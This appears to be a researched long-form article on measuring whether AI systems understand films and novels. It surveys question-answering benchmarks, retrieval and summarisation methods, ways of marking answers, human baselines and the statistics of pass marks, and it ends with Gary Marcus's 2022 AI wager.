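Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models on Movie Facts and Fibs, getting 63.8 per cent of pairs right with frames and subtitles. People got 84.1 per cent. The model got 58.9 with subtitles alone, so the frames added only about five points. With frames alone it got 37.9, less than the 45.4 it got from just the title and release year. By the formula for closed-book runs, having the frames and subtitles gained it about a third of the points it missed with only the title and year. GPT-4o gained even less from the frames, going from 48.8 with subtitles to 49.8 with both.

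On the Hollywood questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.1 per cent and people scored 82.0. The comparison is approximate because the human score comes from 133 questions on ten films, apparently before the researchers removed the questions that models could answer from memory. Some of the human errors came from debatable answer options, and others from easily missed scenes. The long-video models that received only 64 frames did no better than they would have without the film.

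The two human scores also measure different abilities. Viewers of the Hollywood films could go back and look for an answer, while annotators for Movie Facts and Fibs answered from memory, without notes. A model that has the whole film in its context window is closer to the first group, so it is fairer to compare it with people who can check the film. Even so, the annotators working from memory scored 20 points higher than the best model.

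Both gaps are probably smaller by now. Bamman and colleagues used their strongest models only for the closed-book check and tested smaller ones on the films. Google has since released Gemini 4. PPC Land reads Google's own chart as showing that Gemini 3.7 Flash, working as an agent, scores about 90 per cent on 1H-VideoQA, a set of questions about videos roughly an hour long. The questions are not about stories, but the result suggests that length alone is no longer a serious obstacle.

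The screenplay scores in Shaar and colleagues' test also suggest that length isn't the main problem. The screenplays average 31,000 tokens, which fits easily into a context window, yet the best model, Qwen3.8, included only 51 per cent of the points that a full answer required.

None of these sets amounts to the test that Marcus had in mind. The most relevant ones each lack something:

| | Movie Facts and Fibs | Hollywood films | Shaar and colleagues' set |
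|---|---|---|---|
| Complete feature films | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recent films | No | No | Yes, from 2023 on |
| Writers who watched the film | Yes | Yes | No, models using screenplays |
| Answers in the machine's own words | No | No | Yes |
| Model receives the sound | No | Yes, in one run | No |
| Score from human viewers | 84 per cent of pairs | 82 per cent | None |

The screenplay is a weak point in the third set because a finished film can differ from its script. A director may cut a scene or an actor may change a line, and the accepted answer would then describe something that isn't in the film.

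One person could now send a new two-hour film, with its sound, in a single request to a model that accepts video. The tester would still have to get a lawful copy before reviews spread, find people to watch the film and write questions, and find others to answer them.

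## Giving the machine a whole novel

A 100,000-word novel takes about 129,000 tokens, which is less than a fifth of what a two-hour film takes at Gemini's default setting and about an eighth of a Gemini 4 context window. This estimate is based on *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models on 67 books that averaged 98,587 words, or 127,324 tokens. Asking 200 questions about the novel separately would use about 26 million tokens, compared with 137 million for the film.

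In 2024 some novels were still too long for GPT-4o, whose 128,000-token window let it attempt only 617 of the 1,001 items in Karpinska and colleagues' test. Of the 103 novels that Du and colleagues collected, 21 run to between 512,000 and a million tokens, which would still take up from about half to almost all of a Gemini 4 window.

### Three ways to read a long book

The simplest method is to put the whole text in the context window, followed by the question.

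Another method is to fetch passages, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the book into chunks and computes a vector for each, so that chunks with similar content have similar vectors. It does the same for the question and gives the model the closest chunks. Du and colleagues used chunks of 512 tokens and fetched three. For a 100,000-word novel, the model would get three chunks out of about 252, or 1.2 per cent of the text. They also tried a version in which the model wrote up to eight searches of its own before answering. Even if every search returned new chunks, the model would get less than a tenth of the book.

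Summaries cover every page but keep little of each. Some systems read a book segment by segment and rewrite a short memory after each one. Others write summaries of summaries. *Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026) has a model split each chapter into scenes and write a note on each scene. In one version, the software then groups similar scenes, the model summarises each group, and the two steps repeat until no sensible groups remain. In the other, the model reads all the notes at once, picks out the main plotlines and divides them into finer ones. Both versions produce a tree with broad themes at the top and scenes at the bottom.

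Ou and Lapata's system also fetches text. The model receives the question, the tree and the 20 scenes that best match the question. It can answer immediately or choose a plotline and receive more scenes, for up to ten rounds.

### A clue in chapter 2

Suppose that in chapter 2 of a novel a housekeeper burns an unposted letter that would have warned a brother to stay away, and in chapter 30 he comes home. The tester asks the machine why he came.

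A model given the whole book has both scenes, but it still has to connect them across 28 chapters. Nothing in chapter 2 marks the letter as important, and the model has to pick it out from everything else that happens in between.

A search for the brother's return will easily find chapter 30 but probably not chapter 2, which mentions neither the brother nor his return. A model that can search repeatedly may find chapter 2 if a character in chapter 30 remarks that no letter ever came, because it can then search for the letter. Without such a remark, nothing would lead it to search for a letter.

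Summarising may remove the clue before anyone asks about it. Whoever summarises chapter 2 doesn't know what will happen in chapter 30, and may write only that the housekeeper tidied the study. Each further round of summarising drops more detail. A running memory has the same problem even if the model knows the question from the start, because a burned letter doesn't seem relevant to a question about the brother. Ou and Lapata's tree keeps the original scenes, so the model can still retrieve the one with the letter. But the model writes its scene notes one chapter at a time, and if the note on chapter 2 leaves out the letter, the model may not know where to look.

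Models may also emphasize different things in a summary than a human reader would. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared summaries of 150 novels and found that models and people drew on the books in systematically different ways.

Du and colleagues tested three of these methods on the same 1,124 questions:

| Model | Three passages (per cent correct) | Repeated searches (per cent correct) | Whole book (per cent correct) |
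|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |

When the models saw only three passages, the choice of model made little difference. They were either all correct or all wrong on two thirds of the questions, which suggests that the outcome depended mostly on whether the search had found the right text. Of the questions they all missed, 73 per cent were answered correctly by at least one model that could search again.

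The stronger models still did best with the whole book, while GPT-4.1 mini gained almost nothing from it. Most models also did worse as the novels got longer, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy stayed steady at every length up to a million tokens.

For weaker models, the choice of method is less clear. Ou and Lapata tested two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model, on questions about novels. The larger version scored 52 per cent when given as much of the text as it could take in at once, 56 with a running memory and 60 with a storyline tree. The smaller version scored 49, 40 and 51, so the running memory lowered its score. On a set of detective novels, where the answer usually depends on scattered clues, the larger version scored only about 40 per cent even with the best method.

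Small differences between methods are hard to interpret. In *Beyond Linear Context* (2026), a small model read 30 novels in several ways, and most methods scored within two to four points of each other. For one method, accuracy on individual novels ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, but the test had only about 234 questions, or eight per novel. With so few questions, a model with an even chance of answering each one correctly would score 25 per cent or less on about one novel in seven by luck. A test that uses a single novel therefore needs many questions about it.

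### Children's stories and plot summaries

The first large question sets used texts much shorter than novels. *MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013) contains 660 children's stories of 150 to 300 words, written with a vocabulary of about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old is likely to know. In one, a turtle called James pulls all the pudding off the shelves of a grocery store, orders 15 bags of fries at a restaurant and goes home without paying. Each story has four multiple-choice questions, such as what James did after he ordered the fries.

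Richardson and colleagues chose fiction so that a system couldn't look up the answers in an encyclopedia. They also tried to prevent simple word matching by requiring at least two of the four questions about each story to depend on more than one sentence. For most of the stories, if the right answer appeared in the text, at least two of the wrong ones had to appear too. They wrote that the task was beyond the computers of the time. But a 200-word story is one five-hundredth the length of a 100,000-word novel, so a system never had to keep track of anything for long.

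In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) moved to complete books and film scripts, which average about 60,000 tokens. Their dataset has 46,765 questions about 1,567 stories. Paying people to read every story in full would have been impractical, so the workers who wrote the questions saw only a plot summary of each story, about 650 tokens long. They had to imagine testing students who had read the story but not the summary.

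Writing the questions from plot summaries changed what they covered. People who write questions about a passage often ask about a single sentence in it. Plot summaries describe relationships and events that may take many chapters to develop, usually in different words from the story's. One question is how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II*. The summary states that Dana has had a son, Oscar, but a reader of the script has to infer this from the matching scene, in which a man makes faces at a baby called Oscar and tells Dana, "That's a good-looking kid you got there." The workers also wrote the answers in their own words, and only about 30 per cent of these appear word for word in the stories.

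The questions were written from summaries, so they cover only what the summary writer thought worth mentioning, and minor characters, jokes and small clues mostly drop out. A model that saw the summary in training may be able to answer without the story. Mistakes in the summaries can also become mistakes in the test, and other researchers later released a cleaned version called LiteraryQA. In 2017, though, the larger problem was length, because no existing neural model could handle the full stories without extra machinery.

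### Questions from people who had read the book

By 2024, some models could take in a whole novel. For *NovelQA*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators, mostly students of English literature, to write 2,305 questions about 89 novels they already knew. The novels average more than 200,000 tokens. Half of the questions came from templates designed to expose weaknesses the researchers had noticed in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, such as missing small details or losing track of information across several chapters.

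On 100 questions about five of the novels, readers who had not written the questions scored 90 per cent when answering in their own words and 97 per cent when choosing from four options. GPT-4 scored 47 and 72 per cent. Guessing at random whenever it couldn't produce an answer would have raised its score only to about 60 per cent, so it must also have used the options as clues.

All the models did worse when the evidence came after the first 100,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that models struggle with very long inputs. However, the researchers cut the end off any book that didn't fit in a model's context window. GPT-4's window was 128,000 tokens, so it never received the last chapters of many novels, which must explain some of its errors. The set also includes 65 novels in the public domain, which models are likely to have memorised.

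### Pairs of true and false claims

Karpinska and colleagues' NoCha dataset (short for "a novel challenge") avoids most of the memory problem because 63 of its 67 books were published in 2023 and 2024. The other four are classics. People who had already read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about them, one true and one false.

One pair of claims on NoCha's website is about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy novel. In the true claim, Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what kind of portal a "reagents key" opens, and in the false one she can. To judge them, the reader has to know that the key is really the cure for a poison.

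The scoring works as in the film test Movie Facts and Fibs. A model judges one claim at a time, here with the whole book in its context window, and earns a point only if it judges both the true and the false claim in a pair correctly. Guessing by coin toss scores 25 per cent on average, and favouring one answer scores less. A model that answers "true" with probability p, whatever the claim, earns the point with probability p × (1 − p), which falls to zero if it always gives the same answer.

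This is why several models scored below chance in 2024. The best open-weight model, Command R, got 22.5 per cent, and none reached 25. GPT-4o did best overall at 55.8 per cent, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 49.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 48.1. People who had read six of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels. If the labelled claims came in complete pairs, the readers got at least 72 of 76 pairs right, or 95 per cent.

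Pair scoring also reveals contradictions that an ordinary score would hide. GPT-4o judged 77 per cent of single claims correctly, but in 258 of its 617 pairs it gave the same answer to both claims, calling both true 134 times and both false 124 times. In those pairs, it evidently wasn't relying on a consistent account of the story.

Models also sometimes gave correct answers for the wrong reasons. Three of the researchers checked the explanations that models gave for correct answers about seven books these researchers had read. Claude 3 Opus gave a faulty explanation 17 per cent of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so 66 per cent of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who helped a woman dispose of a body, but supported its answer with a quotation that is not in the novel.

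Other errors came from reading too literally. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, a ghost called Clover plays music to cheer up the heroine and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim that described Clover as benevolent, because the text never explicitly calls her that, though most readers would infer it from her actions.

For 121 pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book a reader needs in order to judge the claims:

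| Evidence needed | Share of pairs (per cent) | Six commercial models with the whole book (per cent correct) | GPT-4o with 50 fetched excerpts (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4 | 59.8 | 73.3 |
| A longer passage | 39.7 | 47.6 | 45.8 |
| The whole book | 47.9 | 41.6 | 41.4 |

The 50 excerpts averaged about 17 per cent of a book. They worked well when a sentence or two contained the answer, although only 15 pairs were of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40 per cent on NoCha, but it had scored 100 per cent on an earlier test of finding one unrelated sentence in a text of 128,000 tokens. Finding such a sentence is evidently much easier than judging a claim about a story.

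Extra text can also cause errors. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on the same claims about short stories, giving them either the relevant story alone or the entire collection it came from, which was about six times as long. With the full collection, Claude 3 Opus's score fell by as much as 44.5 points. The Gemini models were largely unaffected.

Models scored 56 per cent on historical novels, 47 per cent on contemporary ones and 39 per cent on fantasy and science fiction. General knowledge is less help in an invented world, where the model has to learn the rules from the book.

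*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that later models have largely mastered NoCha's public sample. This is weak evidence of better reading, because the sample contains only classic novels, which the models probably know from training. Karpinska and colleagues keep the other books' claims private so that developers can't train on them, but reviews of novels from 2023 and 2024 have had plenty of time to reach the training data. Du and colleagues' set gives better evidence of progress, since none of the models tested could answer more than 12 per cent of its questions without the books. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 79.6 per cent, which suggests that it could use a complete novel far better than the models of 2024 could.

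### Details and connections

Models now answer questions about single details very reliably when they have the right part of the book. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), most of the difficulty was in finding that part. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions about long works of fiction correctly when given the relevant chapter. It had helped check the questions, which could have favoured it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, from another company, got 175 right. When software fetched passages by simple similarity instead, both models scored 17.6 per cent. A more elaborate search, which used a map of the story's characters and events, raised the scores to 90 and 84 per cent.

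Events spread over a book are harder, and some kinds are much harder than others. The table compares GPT-4's scores on NovelQA in 2024 with those of the smaller Qwen3 model that Ou and Lapata tested with a storyline tree in 2026:

| What the question is about | GPT-4 (per cent correct) | Qwen3 with a storyline tree (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | 65.9 | 67.3 |
| Characters | 62.0 | 62.2 |
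| Setting | 57.4 | 66.5 |
| Relationships | 41.7 | 38.4 |
| How many times something happens | 21.2 | 22.4 |

The two tests used different models to mark the answers, and neither model is among the strongest available now, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores. Both models did much better on questions about plot and setting than on questions about relationships, which may depend on small hints in many scenes. Both did worst at counting. Fetching scenes can't fix this, because missing a single occurrence makes the answer wrong.

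Counting is also a poor measure of comprehension. Karpinska and colleagues quote a NovelQA question that asks how many times a character called Bran "jumped off and ran". Someone who has just finished the novel probably couldn't answer without checking, but we wouldn't conclude that they had misunderstood the story. A tester who wants to know whether a machine followed the plot should report counting questions separately or leave them out.

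### Judging the whole story

Some questions about a book don't indicate where to look for the answer, such as whether it has a plot hole, an inconsistency that breaks the story's own logic. A careful reader will notice if a spy loses her only passport in chapter 2 and shows it to a border guard in chapter 30. Software that fetches passages is of little use here, because a request to find a contradiction contains no specific details to search for.

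For *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) wrote an algorithm that inserts plot holes into human-written stories, and had people filter the results. A model must then judge whether a story contains a plot hole. Remembering the original isn't enough, because the altered version is new.

They also looked for plot holes in text that models had produced. The rate of detected holes was at least 50 per cent higher in models' summaries than in the human-written originals, and at least twice as high in stories that models had made up. This is another weakness of summaries of summaries, because the model that answers the questions may rely on a contradiction that isn't in the book. A summary can also appear to contain a hole because it leaves out the scene that explains an event. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in longer texts, using summaries of consecutive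 chapters in stretches of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens.

Yu and colleagues tested judgement of a whole novel with 795 short backstories, which models invented for 40 characters in 13 novels. People who knew the books well decided whether each backstory was consistent with the novel. Some conflicts were simple. For example, one backstory had Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, born in London, while the annotators had his birthplace as Cambridge. Others depended on the book's style. In one backstory, a general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* learned magical speed from a hermit, which the annotators rejected because the novel is largely realistic and no general in it uses magic. For 88 per cent of the backstories, the evidence came from more than one part of the book.

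On 100 of these backstories, three people who knew the novels were right 82 per cent of the time and gave sound reasons for 79 per cent. Random guessing would be right about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering from memory, was right 69 per cent of the time but gave sound reasons for only 43 per cent. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web for published analysis, was right 63 per cent of the time and gave sound reasons for 51 per cent. With 40 passages fetched from the novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 63 per cent. It became more likely to reject backstories that the annotators considered consistent, and models with fetched passages often objected to minor or debatable details.

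None of these models received a complete novel, so the results don't show how well they could judge a book they had read in full. The test is also slightly unfair to people, who sometimes forgot or overlooked something. But the gap between answering correctly and justifying the answer would matter in any test that accepts a yes or no without a reason. A machine that answers 69 per cent of questions correctly but can justify its answer on only 43 per cent has guessed, or reasoned badly, on more than a third of its correct answers.

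## Marking the answers and setting a pass mark

Whether a right answer with a faulty reason passes depends on how the test is marked. A tester can use multiple-choice questions, count the words an answer shares with an accepted one, employ human markers, or use a model judge, a language model that marks another system's free-form answers.

### Four ways to mark an answer

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, because software can do it and markers can't disagree. But it rewards guessing. A machine that knows 80 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 85 per cent. The options also act as hints, and GPT-4 scored much higher on NovelQA with them than without them. Zaranis and colleagues avoided multiple choice in their film test because badly written wrong answers distort the scores, and scored pairs of true and false claims instead. Neither format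 requires the machine to explain its answer.

Marking an answer by how many words it shares with an accepted answer lets the machine use its own words, but the mark is often wrong. Suppose the accepted explanation for why Thompson slapped his pocket in *Farmer Boy* is "to check whether his wallet was still there". A machine that answers "he feared that he had lost his money" has understood the scene, but only one of its eight words appears in the accepted answer. The wrong answer "to show that his wallet was still there" has six of its eight words in common with the accepted one.

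Human markers and model judges can both recognise a paraphrase. Human markers are much slower and sometimes disagree, while model judges make mistakes of their own.

### How well automatic marks match human ones

In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) compared these methods on questions from NarrativeQA, after cleaning its test set. They removed film scripts, plays and other texts that weren't prose stories, along with eight books that NarrativeQA had paired with the wrong summaries. A machine could have failed the 320 questions on those eight books however well it read.

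A language model then looked for errors in the remaining 4,223 questions and their accepted answers, and changed 1,608 of them. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the changes. About 95 per cent were sound when the model had changed only the question or only the answers, but 65 per cent were sound when it had changed both, so the researchers discarded every question where both had changed. They also removed duplicates, which left 3,785 questions about 138 books.

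Seven models answered 500 of these questions, and two of the researchers scored every answer from 1 to 5. Bonomo and colleagues then checked whether each automatic method ranked the seven models in the same order as the human markers did. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other:

| Marking method | Given the accepted answers | Given a summary of the book too |
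|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.06 | – |
| Shared words (F1) | 0.06 | – |
| Shared words, allowing for synonyms and word endings (METEOR) | 0.44 | – |
| Similarity of word vectors (BERTScore) | 0.07 | – |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Prometheus 2, a small model trained for marking | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Seven models form 21 pairs. A tau of 0.06 means that the method put about 11 pairs in the same order as people did, about what chance would give, while 0.69 means about 18. One word-matching score ranked the two commercial models last, although Prometheus 2 ranked one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first. The accepted answers average about four tokens, so full-sentence replies probably lost marks for their extra words.

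The summary helped because it let the judge approve a correct answer that was not on the list of accepted answers. An unreleased film has no such summary, so the question writers would have to write one.

The cleaning had less effect on the judges than Bonomo and colleagues suggest. In their figures, agreement with people fell slightly on the cleaned questions for GPT-4.1 without the summary and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with it, although they write that it was consistently higher. The margins of error are also very wide because there were only seven models to rank, and the true value behind the 0.69 could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.98.

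A good ranking also doesn't show that a judge marks single answers correctly. A judge that wrongly rejected a tenth of every model's right answers could still rank the models perfectly, but it could fail a model that deserved to pass a test allowing only one or two mistakes. On other tasks, *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a survey in which model judges agreed with people better than older methods did, but the agreement was still low to moderate and varied widely.

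A one-off test of one machine hardly needs a model to mark the answers. The two markers in Bonomo and colleagues' study spent under half a minute on each answer, so one person could mark 200 short answers in less than two hours. Answers that explain motives or jokes would take longer to mark.

### Marking a summary

A summary shows which parts of a story a machine treats as important, but two good summaries of a novel may have hardly a sentence in common. Markers therefore split the summary into single claims and check each one against the work. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) did this for 26 books of fiction published in 2023 and 2024. Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. Fourteen paid readers, who had already read the books for pleasure, marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted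 evidence from the book where they could. Checking the five summaries of one book took a reader about 11 hours, or more than five minutes per claim.

Readers marked 91 per cent of the claims from the best model, Claude 3 Opus, as faithful, and 69 per cent of those from the weakest, Mixtral. One false claim was that Roman Kitt's father is pressuring him to join the family business. In the book, his father bribes people to get Roman the job he wants. The readers needed indirect reasoning to reject half of the false claims they studied, rather than a sentence that contradicted the claim.

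The markers also need a rule about inference. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a strict rule. A sentence fails unless the source directly supports or trivially implies everything in it, and doubtful sentences fail too. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which deals with summaries of novels, accepts any reasonable conclusion from the text. Wilder never writes that Thompson feared for his wallet, so a marker could reject that claim under the strict rule. A comprehension test needs the lenient rule because it is meant to measure the ability to draw such conclusions. Markers can guard against unsupported conclusions by asking which scenes support them.

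An accurate summary can still omit a key event, such as the murder in a crime novel. Readers found that between a third and two thirds of the summaries omitted key events, depending on the model. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries focused too much on the ending. Before they see the machine's summary, markers therefore need to list the events that any summary must include.

Model judges did badly at checking claims in 2024. Kim and colleagues tested them on 723 claims about seven books. Readers had marked 69 of the claims as false. The best judge, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its context window, scored 0.58 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many false claims it caught with how often it was right when it marked a claim false. A judge that approved every claim would have agreed with the readers 90 per cent of the time while catching no false claims.

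Newer models do better at a related task. In *LongNovel*, models had to decide whether a summary of several chapters contained errors, many of which the researchers had planted. With source texts of about 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash was right 83 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2-chat 74 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 67 per cent. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. There were only 100 summaries at that length, so the top score has a margin of error of about eight points. A common mistake was to treat a paraphrase or a harmless omission as an error. Stronger models are now available, but a model that misjudges one summary in six isn't accurate enough to settle a close result alone.

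### Why "made nothing up" is the stricter demand

A machine answering questions only has to be right about what the tester asks, whereas every claim in a faithful summary has to be true. Claude 3 Opus's summaries averaged about 23 claims. If each claim had a 91 per cent chance of being faithful, independently of the others, only about 11 per cent of the summaries would be faithful throughout. Across all five models, the readers marked every claim as faithful in only five summaries.

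The same multiplication applies to the marker's errors. If a marker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true claims, a flawless summary of 20 claims has only a 36 per cent chance of passing. This happened in *LongNovel* when the researchers split summaries of 64,000-token texts into short segments and required every segment to pass. DeepSeek-v3's accuracy as a marker fell from 68 to 51 per cent, though the stronger GPT-5.2-chat's rose from 81 to 83.

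Marking only against a list of expected points misses invented details. Shaar and colleagues have a judge label each expected claim as stated, contradicted or omitted. Recall is the share of essential claims that the answer states. Precision is the number of expected claims it states, divided by the number it states or contradicts. Suppose a machine correctly explains that Anna flies to Moscow to bring Viktor home because she believes he is a prisoner, then adds that her brother is waiting at the airport. If Anna has no brother, the machine still gets full marks for recall and precision, because the list doesn't mention a brother. To catch the invention, a marker has to split the answer itself into claims, as Kim and colleagues did with summaries.

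Invented details can be convincing because some come from real sources. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to summarise famous books from memory and told them not to use adaptations. DeepSeek-R1's summary of Philip K. Dick's novel *The Man in the High Castle* followed the television series instead. A marker who knew only the series might have approved it. Kim and colleagues found that text printed after the end of a novel could also mislead models, which confused characters with people named in it and sometimes invented whole stories. A tester should remove these pages before giving a machine the book.

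A machine could avoid making things up by writing only two safe sentences, so a rule against invention also needs a minimum length or a list of required events.

### The human baseline

A pass mark also needs a human baseline for comparison, and such baselines are often poorly run. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 of them in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* and found shortcomings in the methods.

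The human test-takers should resemble the audience the test is meant to represent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who receive the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. Bamman and colleagues used co-authors who hadn't written the questions, but these co-authors may watch films more closely than most people. For *Movie Facts and Fibs*, 24 people took part but only one watched each film, so nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a difficult film or an inattentive viewer. Those viewers also heard the soundtrack, while the models received frames and subtitles. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks for details that would be just as useful here: how many people took part, how the testers recruited them, and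 how their working conditions compared with the machine's.

Twenty viewers of one film would give a usable baseline. They could watch it once without notes and answer immediately, then answer again with the film available to check. The first score measures what people understand and remember from one viewing, and the second should be compared with the score of a machine that has the whole film in its context window. The tester should compare the machine with the average viewer, and use the viewers' majority vote to check the accepted answers because it is more accurate than most individuals.

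The second round also helps to explain disagreements. Suppose 17 viewers say that Viktor changed sides before the film begins, and three say he did so in Moscow. If the three change their answers after checking, they had missed or forgotten something, and the question is sound. If 12 viewers think the CIA director is a good man, eight think he isn't, and nobody changes their answer after rewatching, the film is ambiguous on that question. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) gives such cases a separate label instead of forcing markers to choose. In a film test, markers could accept either view if the machine supports it from the film, or the tester could report those questions separately. The tester has to make this choice before seeing the machine's answers, because knowing who got a question wrong could influence whether they call it ambiguous.

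The baseline also limits how high a pass mark can sensibly be. On *Movie Facts and Fibs*, people judged 90.5 per cent of single claims correctly, so a mark of 95 per cent would fail the average viewer. A tester who wants 95 per cent has to use questions that nearly every attentive viewer gets right. The tester then has to measure the baseline again with new viewers, because the first group's score will be too high on questions chosen because that group got them right.

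### Putting a number on "reliably"

Marcus's 2022 wager requires a machine to answer questions about a novel "reliably", without giving a figure. A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time could reasonably be called reliable, but it would answer 20 questions without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). One wrong answer in 20 is therefore weak evidence that a machine is less accurate than that.

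At the usual 95 per cent confidence, a perfect score on 20 questions supports a true accuracy of only about 86 per cent or more, because a machine that is right 86 per cent of the time would get a perfect score about 5 per cent of the time. In general, n correct answers in a row support an accuracy of at least p, where pⁿ = 0.05. Supporting an accuracy of at least 95 per cent takes 59 correct answers in a row.

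A test that allows no mistakes will also fail many good machines. Each of these tests supports a true rate of at least 95 per cent, with the same confidence:

| Questions | Mistakes allowed | Chance that a machine with a true rate of 98 per cent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30 per cent |
| 93 | 1 | 44 per cent |
| 124 | 2 | 55 per cent |

The longer tests give a good machine a better chance of passing without making it easier for a weak one. Marking errors can also make a good machine fail. If markers wrongly reject one right answer in 50, a machine that answers every question correctly has only a 30 per cent chance of passing the 59-question test.

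These calculations assume that the questions are independent, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. Questions about the same film are not independent. A machine that misses Viktor's change of sides will probably also fail to explain why he asks for Anna's escape route and why guards are waiting at the border.

In an extreme case, a machine might answer every question correctly about nine films in ten and every question wrongly about the tenth. It answers 90 per cent of questions correctly overall, but if it is tested on a single film, it has a 90 per cent chance of answering 59 questions in a row correctly. If its mistakes were scattered at random, that chance would be 0.2 per cent.

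If the tester draws 59 questions at random from a large pool about one film and the machine gets them all right, the result supports a rate of at least 95 per cent on that pool, but it is weak evidence about the next film. For a claim about films in general, the tester has to count films instead of questions. Passing 20 new films out of 20 supports a pass rate of at least 86 per cent, and passing 59 out of 59 supports at least 95 per cent.

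Published margins of error often don't account for correlation between answers about the same work. Bamman and colleagues give Gemini 3 Flash's score on the whole film a margin of 3.8 points either way, which treats their 628 questions about 61 films as independent. If answers about the same film had a correlation of only 0.1, the margin would be about 5.3 points.

### A checklist for the pass mark

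- Decide whether the result will apply to one film or to films in general, and choose enough films to support it.
- Before the machine receives the film, publish the number of questions, the mistakes allowed and the number of attempts. A machine that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of a perfect score on 20 questions, but a 48 per cent chance of getting at least one in five attempts with new questions each time.
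- Set the mark no higher than a fresh group of ordinary viewers can reach under the same conditions.
- Settle the accepted answers and the ambiguous questions from the viewers' responses alone.
- Mix the viewers' answers with the machine's, and have two people mark them all without knowing whose they are.
- Set separate limits for wrong answers, missing events and invented claims.
- Publish every answer with its mark, so that others can check the decision.

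## Settling a bet on the result

In 2022, Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that no machine would be able to do several things by 2029, including following a film or a novel. He set no pass mark for the film or novel test and left the ground rules for the two sides to agree, but Musk did not reply. In December 2024, Marcus agreed a smaller bet on similar terms with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Judges will have to decide that bet after the end of 2027.

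### The offer to Elon Musk

On 30 May 2022, Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that 2029 felt like a pivotal year. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes the rest of the tweet: "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." For the wager, Marcus defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as intelligence that is general and adaptable, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who brought the term into its current use, said he was happy with that definition.

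Marcus published his open letter the next day, 31 May. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things, which he listed from the easiest for most people to those that take the most expertise:

1. Watch a film and give an accurate account of what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motives, going beyond the literal text.
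3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking to someone who isn't an expert, without just gluing existing libraries together.
5. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five tasks, and Marcus would win if it managed two or fewer. An AI that passed the film and novel tests would need only one more, which could be code or proofs, so Musk could win without AI passing the cooking test.

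In June 2024, Marcus added that a single system had to meet the three conditions, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". The letter does not include this rule in the version The Next Web reprinted in 2022. If Musk had accepted the original terms, he could have argued that a video model, a coding program and a proof program together met them.

The wording also changed within days of the letter. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, asked for a machine that could watch "movies" and read "novels", in the plural, and show a real understanding of the material. A judge could accept one film under the letter but would probably want several under the later article.

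Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer and academic, was the first to match Marcus's $100,000, and other experts raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the wager on the foundation's website beside an earlier bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. The organisers of the World Summit AI conference offered to host a debate. Musk had not answered by 7 June.

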